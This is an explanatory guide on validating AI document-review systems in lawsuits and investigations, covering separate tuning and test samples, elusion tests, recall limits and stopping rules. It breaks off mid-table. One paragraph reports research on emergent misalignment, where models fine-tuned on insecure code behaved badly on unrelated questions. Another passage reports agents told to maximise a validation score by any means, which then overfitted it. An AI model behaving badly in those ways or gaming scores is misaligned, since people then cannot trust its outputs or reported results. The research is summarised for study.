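Random cases show what is ordinary in a collection, but they include few relevant ones when relevant cases are rare, so people who tune systems also look for unusual cases on purpose. In an article for Conventus Law, a legal website, Ben Sexton of JND, a firm that runs document reviews, describes a project with 197,010 documents to review in a contract dispute. The team combined random documents with borderline ones, documents from each cluster of similar texts, and a random document for each search term. It then revised the instructions over 13 rounds, using 206 documents in all.

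At a panel reported by Conventus Law, Michallynn Demiter of Bayer said that sampling from every cluster had turned up something unexpected each time. The panelists also warned that correcting one odd case may create another, which they took as a sign that the instructions were about as good as they would get. (JND sells these reviews and the panel included an employee of Relativity, which makes the software, so they have an interest in the method.)

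Deliberately chosen cases can't show how well a system does on the whole collection. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 relevant messages are ordinary, and the system finds 798 of those, or 84%. The other 50 are in slang, and it finds 2, so its overall recall is 80%. An investigator who collected 50 messages of each kind would measure about 44%, and one who collected only slang would measure 4%. Both would learn something about the system's trouble with slang, but only a random sample has the two kinds in their true proportions, apart from chance variation.

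Emory therefore reported raw counts for the hand-picked sets and didn't extrapolate from them. The team also sampled the 4,618 documents in which the model had found none of the nine issues. In that sample, 9% of the documents were relevant, although of low importance, so the model had probably missed around 400 relevant ones in total.

### Tune on one sample, test on another

An investigator who wants both a better system and an honest estimate needs two separate samples:

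1. Draw a random sample from the whole collection for the final test. Have someone who won't do the tuning label it and keep the labels.
2. Draw another sample for tuning and add odd cases to it. Leave out copies of the test messages and anything from the same threads, since tuning on near-copies would make the test too easy.
3. Tune the system until further changes stop helping.
4. Freeze the model version, instructions, supplied material and threshold.
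5. Run the frozen system on the test sample once, and report the result whether it is good or bad.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend much the same order for lawsuits: develop, validate, then apply. They add that whoever writes the instructions should not see the test documents. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, but this advice makes it harder to overstate how well the company's product works.

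The final test can take more work than the tuning. Sexton's team spent 11.5 hours on its 13 rounds and 18 hours on a random test sample of 1,000 documents. (The number needed depends mainly on prevalence and on how precise the estimate must be.)

If the result is bad, the investigator can study the mistakes and tune again. The test sample then becomes tuning data, so the revised system has to be tested on a fresh random sample. Setting aside a spare sample at the start is sensible.

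### Why the best of twenty looks better than it is

Suppose an investigator writes twenty versions of the instructions and tries each on the same 100 documents. Each version would be right on 80% of the whole collection. On 100 documents, chance typically moves a score by about 4 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04). If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 87% on average. The investigator picks that version and reports 87%, but it will be right on only 80% of new documents.

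With 1,000 documents, the best version would score only about 82%. The effect is also smaller when the versions share most of their wording and so fail on the same documents. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows that the correction depends on this overlap. A correlation of 0.75 between the versions' scores would cut the 7 extra points by about half.

Usually some versions really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the top score then overstates the winner's advantage on average:

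overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of versions (1.87 for twenty). In the example, h² is 0 and σ is 4 points, so the formula gives 7.5 points, which is slightly too high because it assumes bell-shaped errors. If real differences and chance contributed equally to the variance, with chance still at 4 points, σ would be 5.7. The winner would then score more than 10 points above the average version, but only about 5 of those points would reflect a real difference. Picking the top scorer is still the right choice, but its score needs checking on new documents.

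Experiments with real instructions show the same problem. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the instructions of two smaller models over up to three rounds. When GPT-5 changed the instructions, accuracy rose on average by 7.9 points on the examples used to pick the best version, but by only 5.2 points on a held-out test. On a task about hearsay evidence, gains of 12 and 20 points on the first set became a loss of 2 and a gain of 2 on the test. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately included test examples in the feedback, and accuracy was 95.3% instead of 73.4%.

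Scoring instructions on the same questions used to choose them can inflate the score and lead users to the wrong decision. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions and found that this practice overstated the best instructions' performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. In the worst combination, the score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in only 15 of 44 comparisons. The researchers' own method, which repeatedly splits the questions into some for choosing and others for scoring, was right in 42. However, the standard used to judge the results suited their method, since both spread the choice over several good versions of the instructions.

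Tuning on very few examples can make a system worse. In *MAGE* (2026), instructions that a program had optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the starting instructions scored 62.4%. *BayesPO* (2026) fitted instructions to six examples, and on one task the resulting instructions included a needlessly specific rule about length. Their accuracy was 49%, compared with 81% for instructions from another method.

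### What happened to heavily reused tests

Researchers worried about reused tests long before language models became common. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed the problem with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random features, and assigned the labels at random. They kept features that happened to match the labels in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 best. It scored over 63% on the test cases, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new cases.

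Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test labels. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the test data, the program only confirms it. Otherwise, it gives a correction with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about individual test cases that it is hard to fit a classifier to them, even over many rounds. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false 63%.

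Two famous collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, remained more reliable as benchmarks than this experiment would suggest. Researchers had compared models on them for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newer, better models tended to lose less. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

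*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the replication matched image quality. The replication used how often people agreed with an image's label, and noise in that measure biased the selection. After a correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, asked the same question about AI agents that develop models by themselves. The agents overfitted very little when they tried a range of approaches and saw only scores, probably because their successful strategies were simple enough to describe in about 32 tokens. When the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved versions scored more than 10% better on that data than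 on held-out data.

This is little reassurance for an investigator with 100 labelled messages, because Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation cases per task. If an agent makes 50 attempts and learns only whether each one is an improvement, their mathematical guarantee limits the error to 4.7 points with 5,000 cases, but only to 33 points with 100.

### Side effects of further training

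Changing a model's weights can make it worse at things it already did well. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues questioned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, many times about each of a large set of facts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

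The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did, it made up more answers to other questions. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about the best-known facts correctly when training stopped at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded something.

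Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. When the researchers instead replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know", the model answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% even after long training. The researchers tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found a similar pattern. Accuracy on familiar facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. It stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts. An investigator should therefore supply the names and account numbers in a case as reference material rather than train the model on them.

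Further training can also weaken a model's general abilities. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) compared methods in six combinations of model and task. Standard training gave the best results in the chosen field but severely reduced general performance, and most existing remedies lost much of the gain in that field. According to *RAFT* (2026), the usual remedies include mixing general examples into the training data and changing only some of the weights. Someone who trains a model on English office email and also uses it for other languages should retest it in those languages.

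In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect of tuning. Models they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the intended task before the bad behaviour appeared, so stopping early helped here as well.

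*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled. It compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of training in general. These results don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would react this way. The risk is presumably small for a system that only sorts messages into relevant and irrelevant, and larger for one that also writes summaries or advises the investigator.

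### When the supplier updates the model

Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new test if the instructions change, the supplier updates the model, or the documents change substantially. An update can shift the scores, so the old threshold lets through more or fewer messages. Instructions written to work around the old model's tendencies may no longer suit the new one. Weights tuned for the old version generally won't work with a new one, so the user may have to repeat the training.

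An update that improves overall accuracy can still make some correct predictions wrong. A 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, cited by Mitra and Mahmud, examined updates to hosted models that detected toxic language. It found that 10.9% of individual predictions got worse, and that some correct predictions became wrong in 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved. Suppose a new version finds 82 of 100 relevant test messages and the old one found 80. The new version may have found 10 that the old one missed, and missed 8 that the old one found. If all 8 come from one suspect's phone, the update has made the model worse at finding relevant messages on that phone.

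If nobody has used the results of the old test sample for tuning, the investigator can rerun it and compare the answers message by message. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which at least gives the investigator time to do this.

The system may also be updated partway through a search. The excluded messages will then have been rejected by two versions, only one of which the investigator has tested. If the investigator records the version beside each result, they can find the messages that the untested version handled and run them again or test them separately.

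## How large a test shows that a system misses little?

After tuning and freezing a search system, an investigator has to decide how many messages to label for the final test. The number depends mostly on how many missed messages the investigator needs to rule out. When relevant messages are rare, the number is usually larger than people expect.

In the example of 100,000 messages, the investigator has read the 5,000 that the system reported and found 800 relevant ones. The excluded pool of 95,000 contains another 200, but a real investigator wouldn't know this number and could only try to put a limit on it.

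### Why the hits can't show what is missing

Reading the 5,000 hits gives the precision, 16%, but not the recall. Recall is 100% if none of the 95,000 excluded messages is relevant, and under 1% if all of them are. The hits could be the same in both cases, so an upper limit on missed messages calculated from the hits alone must be at least 95,000 to be correct in both.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this comparison to prove that labels from the reported items alone can never guarantee a useful limit on how many items the system misses. This holds even if someone reads every reported item and has any number of unlabelled messages.

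The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible collection. An investigator who makes some assumptions can learn a little more from the hits. For example, if relevant messages become steadily rarer as the score falls, and the lowest-scoring hits are nearly all irrelevant, there are probably few relevant messages just below the threshold. But the slang messages all score 1%, far below the threshold, so an investigator who reasoned this way would miss them.

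### The least work that any test needs

Some of the labels must therefore come from the excluded pool, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum for how many. Suppose a test should rule out 50 or more missed messages. If the pool contains no relevant messages, the test labels a sample of the pool, finds nothing relevant, and correctly reports that fewer than 50 were missed. If 50 random messages in the pool were relevant instead, the test would give the same report, and it would be wrong, unless it happened to label one of those 50.

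If the test labels T messages, the chance that they include any of the 50 is at most 50 × T/95,000. A test that labels too few will therefore give too many false reports. In general, the average number of labels must be at least

(1 − β − δ) × N0/m

where N0 is the size of the excluded pool, m is the number of missed items to rule out, δ is the permitted chance of a false report, and β is the permitted chance that the test fails to give a report when nothing is missing. With δ and β both at 5%, the minimum for the investigator is 0.9 × 95,000/50, or 1,710 labels.

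The minimum applies even to a test that chooses each message based on the previous labels and also reads all the hits. A simple random sample needs about 5,700 labels for the same job, so a better method could save at most about 70% of the work. The theorem doesn't show that any method saves that much.

### The rule of three

The figure of 5,700 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of the excluded pool that is relevant. A random message from the pool is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, so n random messages are all irrelevant with probability (1 − p)^n. The investigator looks for the largest p at which a sample with no relevant messages would still turn up 5% of the time:

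(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n random cases include no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out a risk of 3%.

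*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) applies the rule to election fraud and gives an easily remembered version, in which the auditor tests enough items to expect three bad ones if fraud is at the level they want to rule out. For 99% confidence, the auditor tests enough to expect five. The rule works even if someone deliberately hid the bad items, as long as they can't predict which items the auditor will draw.

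The limit of 3/n doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand with a small share of black grains, where a handful is equally informative whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But 3/n limits the rate of missed messages, and the number that rate allows grows with the pool. If a sample of 1,500 contains nothing relevant, the limit is 0.2%, or up to 190 messages in a pool of 95,000 and 1,900 in a pool ten times as large. An investigator who cares about the number of missed messages therefore needs a bigger sample for a bigger pool.

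### What a sample of 1,500 can show

Suppose the investigator labels 1,500 random messages from the excluded pool, which takes 25 hours at one a minute. Lawyers call this an elusion test. If the sample contains relevant messages, the 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The table takes the 800 relevant hits as known.

| Relevant messages in the sample | Estimated number missed | Upper limit on number missed | Estimated recall | Recall assured with 95% confidence |
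|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 190 | 100% | 81% |
| 1 | 63 | 300 | 93% | 73% |
| 2 | 127 | 400 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 190 | 490 | 81% | 62% |

The number 190 appears twice but means different things. If the sample contains no relevant messages, 190 is about the most that the system is likely to have missed. If it contains three, 190 is the best estimate of how many the system missed, and the true number could well be more than twice as high. Because the pool actually contains 200 relevant messages, the investigator should expect to find about three in the sample, and would find none in only about 4% of samples. The user of a system with a true recall of 80% will therefore usually be able to promise a recall of not much more than 60%.

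In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a system selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and excludes the other 70,000. They label 300 of the excluded sentences. If none is relevant, the system has missed at most 853 relevant sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample raises that limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668. Nobody has read all 30,000 selected sentences, so they also label 500 of those and find 100 relevant. The best estimate is then that 6,000 of the selected sentences are relevant, but chance could have inflated it, so they use a lower limit of 4,983. If the excluded sample contains nothing relevant, recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or about 85%. One relevant sentence in that sample would lower this minimum to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%.

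(Each of the two limits may be wrong 2.5% of the time, so that together they are wrong at most 5% of the time. This raises the 3 in the rule to 3.7.)

A sample of 300 is enough there because relevant sentences are common. In the investigator's pool, even if none of 300 labeled messages were relevant, the search could still have missed 950 relevant messages. With 800 found, recall could then be as low as 46%.

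### How the work grows

The rule of three also gives the sample size needed to rule out b missed messages, 3 × 95,000/b. This is slightly too high, because the calculation assumes that each message drawn goes back into the pool and can be drawn again. Rivest corrects for this with the formula N0 × (1 − e^(−3/b)), where N0 is the size of the pool, here 95,000.

| Missed messages to rule out | Recall assured | Labels, simple rule | Labels, corrected | Hours at one a minute |
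|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 1,425 | 1,410 | 24 |
| 100 | 89% | 2,850 | 2,810 | 47 |
| 50 | 94% | 5,700 | 5,530 | 92 |
| 10 | 99% | 28,500 | 24,620 | 410 |
| 1 | 100% | more than the pool | 90,270 | 1,505 |

All these figures assume that the sample contains nothing relevant. The last row applies to an investigator who wants to state that nothing relevant remains. To have a 95% chance of catching a single missed message, they would have to read 95% of the pool, so sampling would save them little reading.

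The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that missed 40 messages meets the target of fewer than 50, but it would pass only 8% of the time, because a sample of 5,700 would usually include at least one of the 40. Even a system that missed 10 would pass only about 54% of the time. An investigator who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample. With about 9,000 labels, the investigator could find one relevant message in the sample and still rule out 50 misses.

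### Sample sizes that sound better than they are

Reports on document searches often describe the sample by its margin of error. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), "±5% at a 95% confidence level" means only that somebody drew 385 random documents, and ±2% means 2,400. The margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the pile the sample came from, not to recall.

If 385 random messages from the excluded pool contain nothing relevant, the best estimate of recall is 100%, but the assured recall is only 52%, because up to about 740 relevant messages may remain in the pool. If the pool held 200 relevant messages, a sample of 385 would still contain none of them 44% of the time, and someone who reported only the best estimate would then report a recall of 100%.

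Webber points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that people who test their own search and report only a single best estimate have an incentive to take a small sample, since it is less likely to contain anything they missed. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, the search finds 25% of the relevant documents, but estimates based on samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%.

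Sampling a fixed percentage is no better a rule. Rivest notes that a 1% sample is appropriate only for ruling out 300 or more bad items. For the investigator, a 1% sample means 950 labels and an assured recall of 73%.

Some software and reports give a range for recall, but the range can be wrong too. A common method assumes that errors follow a symmetric bell curve, which is a poor assumption when the sample includes few missed documents or none. Webber simulated searches typical of lawsuits and found that this method's 95% ranges included the true recall only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 search competition, the method gave a range of 49% to 107%, although recall cannot exceed 100%. Webber recommends a different method, whose ranges included the true recall 95% of the time on average. In the lawsuit simulations, its ranges averaged 28 percentage points wide, which fairly reflects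 how imprecise estimates from such samples are.

### Sampling the whole collection, or parts of it

The investigator could instead draw 1,500 messages from the whole collection, not just the excluded pool, and see what share of the relevant ones the system reported. This method is easy to explain and needs no assumption about the hits. But at 1% prevalence, the sample contains only about 15 relevant messages, and the labels on the rest add almost nothing to the estimate. If the system reported 12 of the 15, the estimated recall is 80% but the assured recall is only 56%.

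*Difficulty of Recall Estimation* (Darrell, 2018) puts the number of documents to review at about 400 divided by the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that is 40,000 documents, which would include about 400 relevant ones, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about four percentage points. At 20% prevalence, 2,000 documents would be enough.

It is usually better to divide the collection into parts, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. The reported and excluded messages are the obvious strata. If nobody has read the reported messages, Webber suggests using about 20% of the labels on them and 80% on the excluded messages. This split suits a wide range of searches but gives a less exact figure for precision. If somebody has read all the reported messages, every label can go to the excluded ones. The number of labels this saves depends on how much of the collection is excluded. Anthony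 and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that when a fifth is excluded, sampling the whole collection takes five times as many labels for the same limit on missed items. In the investigator's case 95% is excluded, so sampling only the excluded messages would save few labels.

The investigator can also divide the pool by score. The 15,000 messages just below the threshold contain 150 of the 200 missed ones, and the other 80,000 contain 50. If the investigator labels 600 messages from the first group and 900 from the second, the estimate of the number missed will typically be off by about 90, compared with about 110 for 1,500 messages drawn at random from the whole pool. A random sample would need about 2,300 messages to be as accurate as the divided one.

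A better estimate doesn't always mean a better guarantee. Suppose the 600 labels turn up six relevant messages and the 900 turn up none. The estimate is 150 missed messages, but adding a separate limit for each group, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose, gives a total of about 650. That is worse than the 490 from an ordinary sample with three relevant messages, because the sum allows for bad luck in both groups at once. Webber's method combines the groups less conservatively, but its 95% is an average over many searches and may not hold for a particular one. Investigators should choose the groups and the method of calculation before they see any labels, or they will be tempted to pick whichever gives the most favorable result.

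### When the labels are wrong

All of these limits assume that the person who labels the sample makes no mistakes. If that person recognizes only 70% of relevant messages, some that the system missed will go unnoticed even when they are in the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that dividing the limit by 0.7 restores the guarantee, provided that the person recognizes at least 70% of relevant messages. When none of 1,500 labeled messages is found relevant, the limit rises from 190 to about 270 and the guaranteed recall falls from 81% to 75%.

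Labelling irrelevant messages as relevant can do more damage than the opposite mistake. If a labeller does this to just 0.2% of 1,500 irrelevant messages, the three false finds lower the assured recall from 81% to 62%. A second person should check every find. They should also check some of the messages labelled irrelevant, because checking the finds alone can only make the system look better.

People also make mistakes when they review the hits. The investigator read 5,000 of them and rejected 4,200. If 2% of those rejections were wrong, the inquiry lost 84 relevant messages that the system had found. An elusion test can't detect these errors, because it samples only messages that the system excluded.

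ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists, uses an invented review of 5 million documents to illustrate the problem. Reviewers accept 250,000, reject 750,000 and never see the other 4 million. A sample of the unseen documents, called the elusion sample, suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant. From that sample alone, recall is 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that 10% of the accepted ones are irrelevant and 40% of the rejected ones are relevant. Recall is then 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

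Most of that drop comes from the very high error rate of 40%. At 4%, recall would be 67%. The author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But his arithmetic is right, and the problem does occur in practice. ACEDS also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which recall was estimated at 100% from an elusion sample, but at 64% from an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection.

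Software may not catch these mistakes either. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, describes two tests to choose from. One samples only the excluded documents, and the other samples from all documents and also estimates recall. Even the second test assumes that earlier human decisions were correct and doesn't send those documents back to reviewers. The manual states that the test doesn't check for human error, and it recommends separate quality checks.

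Labellers may also be biased if they know that the system has already rejected every message they see. The investigator can avoid this by mixing in some hits, including ones that an earlier reader rejected, and hiding each message's source.

### Small groups and later changes

Even if the system missed few relevant messages in the whole pool, it may have missed a much larger share in a small part of it. Suppose 2,000 of the 95,000 excluded messages come from one suspect's phone. A random sample of 1,500 includes about 32 of them. If the whole sample contains nothing relevant, the system may still have missed up to 190 relevant messages. All of them could be on that phone, where they would make up nearly one in ten of the excluded messages.

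To show that fewer than 1% of the phone's excluded messages are relevant, the investigator needs to label about 300 of them and again find none relevant. With ten phones, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 40%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari address this by making each limit stricter, so that all ten are correct with 95% confidence. This raises the number of labels per phone from 299 to 528.

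That only works for groups the investigator can name. If 48 of the 200 missed messages are in slang that nobody has noticed, a random sample of 1,500 will contain none of the 48 almost half the time. When the sample does contain a missed message, its content can be more useful than its effect on the recall estimate, because even one message in slang gives the investigator words to search for.

The limit also applies only to the pool that the investigator sampled. If the police seize another phone with 20,000 messages after the test, the earlier labels can't limit how many relevant messages the system misses on it, just as labels on the hits can't limit the misses in the excluded pool. The investigator needs to sample the new phone too, unless they are willing to assume that it resembles the old ones.

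Repeating a test until it succeeds weakens it too. Suppose the investigator finds relevant messages in the sample, adjusts the system and draws a fresh sample. If the adjustments achieve nothing and the system still misses 190 messages, each new sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one false success is 23%. Using one sample both to decide when to stop searching and to report the final recall causes a similar problem. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this practice as common and warns that it biases the reported range.

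One solution is to fix the number of rounds in advance and divide the 5% between them. With two rounds, each gets a 2.5% limit, which takes about 23% more labels per round. Each round also needs new messages, because the system may have learned from the old ones. Relativity, for example, trains on the test documents if the user rejects the result and resumes the project.

### When a cheaper test is reasonable

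A small sample can quickly show that recall is terrible, though it can't prove that recall is high. If the investigator's 800 relevant hits were only 20% of the total, the excluded pool would contain 3,200 relevant messages, and a random sample of just 100 messages from that pool would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Labeling the sample takes less than two hours, and there is rarely a good reason to skip it.

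This check makes sense while the investigator is still tuning the system, because the result only has to show whether to continue. Relativity's manual says that testing only the excluded documents is quicker early in a project, but it recommends the fuller test to users who are unsure. Near the end of a review, the two tests take about the same effort because people have already labelled most of the high-scoring documents.

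A weak test can also be enough for the final result if the investigator only wants leads. If none of the 300 labelled messages is relevant, the test assures a recall of just 46%, but the investigator can return to the excluded pool later. The test is not enough for someone who must disclose every message that might clear a defendant, or who plans to delete the excluded messages, because they may be unable to recover a missed message.

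Whichever test the investigator chooses, the report should give the counts, such as "we read 300 of the 95,000 excluded messages and found none relevant, so up to about 950 relevant messages may remain". A reader can then judge whether the result is good enough for a purpose the investigator didn't have in mind.

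## What have tests of AI document review in lawsuits shown?

In large lawsuits in the United States, Ireland and other common-law countries, each side must search its own files and give the other side whatever is relevant. There can be hundreds of millions of documents to search, and a party that misses too many relevant ones may have to search again. The other side never sees the documents that the review software excludes, so it has good reason to ask how anyone knows the software found enough.

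Lawyers and researchers have argued about whether a system has learned enough for longer than most other users of machine learning. A US federal court first approved machine learning for document review in 2012, partly because studies had measured its accuracy. A tutorial at ICAIL (2025), a conference on AI and law, describes this kind of document search as the largest and most established use of AI in law.

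The law requires a search to be reasonable but not complete. According to an article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), lawyers widely accept a recall of 70–75%. At that level, an investigator would miss 250 to 300 of 1,000 relevant messages.

### Continuous active learning

Many large reviews train the software while people are reading the documents, a method called continuous active learning. A typical version works like this:

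1. Write a short description of what is relevant and treat it as the first relevant document.
2. Add 100 random documents and provisionally label them irrelevant.
3. Train a classifier on these and on every document that a person has labelled so far.
4. Rank the unread documents by score.
5. Have a person read and label the documents at the top.
6. Replace the 100 random documents with new ones and return to step 3.

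Suppose a message near the top of the ranking contains both "offshore" and an unfamiliar slang word. Once a person labels it relevant, the slang word gains weight, and other messages that use it move up. The system can thus learn words that nobody thought to search for. But if the slang messages share no features with the relevant messages found so far, they stay near the bottom and nobody reads them.

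In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols*, Cormack and Grossman compared random and non-random ways of choosing training documents on eight review tasks, four of them from actual legal matters. Reviewers had to read less with active learning than with training on randomly chosen documents to reach the same recall.

With an ordinary classifier, an investigator decides that the training is sufficient and then runs the system on the rest of the collection. In continuous active learning, every document a person reads both trains the system and is part of the search. When the person stops reading, the training also stops, and the unread documents are excluded. Whoever decides to stop is therefore judging that reading more wouldn't find enough relevant documents to justify the effort.

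### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop reviewing when new batches contain few relevant documents. This can end the review while relevant messages written in slang remain at the bottom of the ranking.

Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe another common rule in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. A review team estimates the number of relevant documents from a random sample and stops after finding 70% of that number. If 15 of 1,500 random messages are relevant, the estimate for 100,000 messages is 1,000, so the team stops after finding 700 relevant messages. But a sample with only 15 relevant messages is also compatible with a total of about 1,650, which would make recall only 42%.

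Other rules can guarantee a recall target with a stated probability. In one, the investigator draws messages at random until T of them are relevant, without telling the software which ones they are. The review then continues until the software's ranking has brought up all T. It can stop short of 70% recall only if all T are among the first 70% of relevant messages to come up, which has a probability of at most 0.7^T. That limit is about 34% when T is three and 4% when T is nine.

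If 1% of the messages are relevant, finding nine relevant ones takes about 900 random draws. To be 95% sure of finding at least 95% of the relevant messages, the investigator would need 59 hidden messages and about 5,900 draws. A poor ranking makes the review longer but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. The documents were research papers, so the results may not apply to lawsuits.

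| When the review stops | Relevant papers found | Collection left unread |
|---|---|---|
| The yield falls, looser setting | 90.9% | 74.7% |
| The yield falls, stricter setting | 100% | 7.9% |
| All 3 hidden papers have come up | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| All 5 hidden papers have come up | 99.9% | 33.2% |
| Estimated recall reaches 70%, looser setting | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| The medical answer seems settled | 41.5% | 74.1% |

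The looser rule of thumb saved a lot of reading but missed 9% of the relevant papers. The rules based on hidden papers or a recall estimate found nearly all of them but required more reading. The rule with a 70% recall target reached 98%.

The last rule ignores recall and stops the review once the evidence puts a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, clearly above or below a chosen level. Reviews stopped this way led to the same conclusion as the full evidence for 92.6% of the questions, although they found well under half of the relevant papers. This approach makes sense when many documents help answer the same question, but not when someone must disclose every message that might clear a defendant.

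### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test comparing two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal requirements, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

The generative tool, aiR for Review, took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. The older tool, which uses continuous active learning, needed a team of 24 people to spend 1,123 hours labelling documents. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says that the company's reviewers, who did this labelling, did not know they were in a study. An expert then judged 1,000 randomly chosen documents without seeing the generative tool's results and found 73 relevant.

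| | Generative tool | Older tool with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% interval for recall | 77.9–94.2% | 52.3–75.3% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% interval for precision | 22.8–35.0% | 30.4–48.4% |

The gap in recall is too large for chance in sampling to plausibly explain. But the generative tool also flagged far more documents. The figures imply that it flagged about 10,100 in the whole collection, compared with about 5,400 for the older tool and its reviewers.

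Keeling, who led the study, defends this trade-off in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website. He argues that the extra reading is often worthwhile in high-stakes cases. He also says that the study is not a universal benchmark and that its results depend on the documents, the instructions and the people supervising the work.

The older tool's check of its excluded documents had reported 100% recall because it couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. The software also trains on those rejections, as Redgrave's paper notes in a passage that ACEDS quotes. Redgrave therefore attributes the 64% to the whole process, including the reviewers and quality control, not just the algorithm.

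The expert also made mistakes, or at least changed his mind. After the blind test, he looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the generative tool had reported, this time with the tool's reasons and citations, and changed 10 of them to relevant. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents by his own revised standard. Nobody checked whether the tool's reasoning would also have changed his mind about documents he had accepted. There was also no second expert, so the study can't show whether his changes were correct.

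### Why the two recall figures are not comparable

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed Redgrave's data in October 2026. They mainly object that the two recall figures measure different tasks. A document counted as found by the older tool only if a contract reviewer also accepted it, while the generative tool's results did not have to pass that review.

When documents must pass through two stages, the recall of the stages multiplies. The older tool put 97.2% of the relevant documents in front of reviewers, who accepted about 66% of those, which gives the final recall of 64%. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with both tools under the same conditions:

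| | Reviewers have the final say | The tool has the final say |
|---|---|---|
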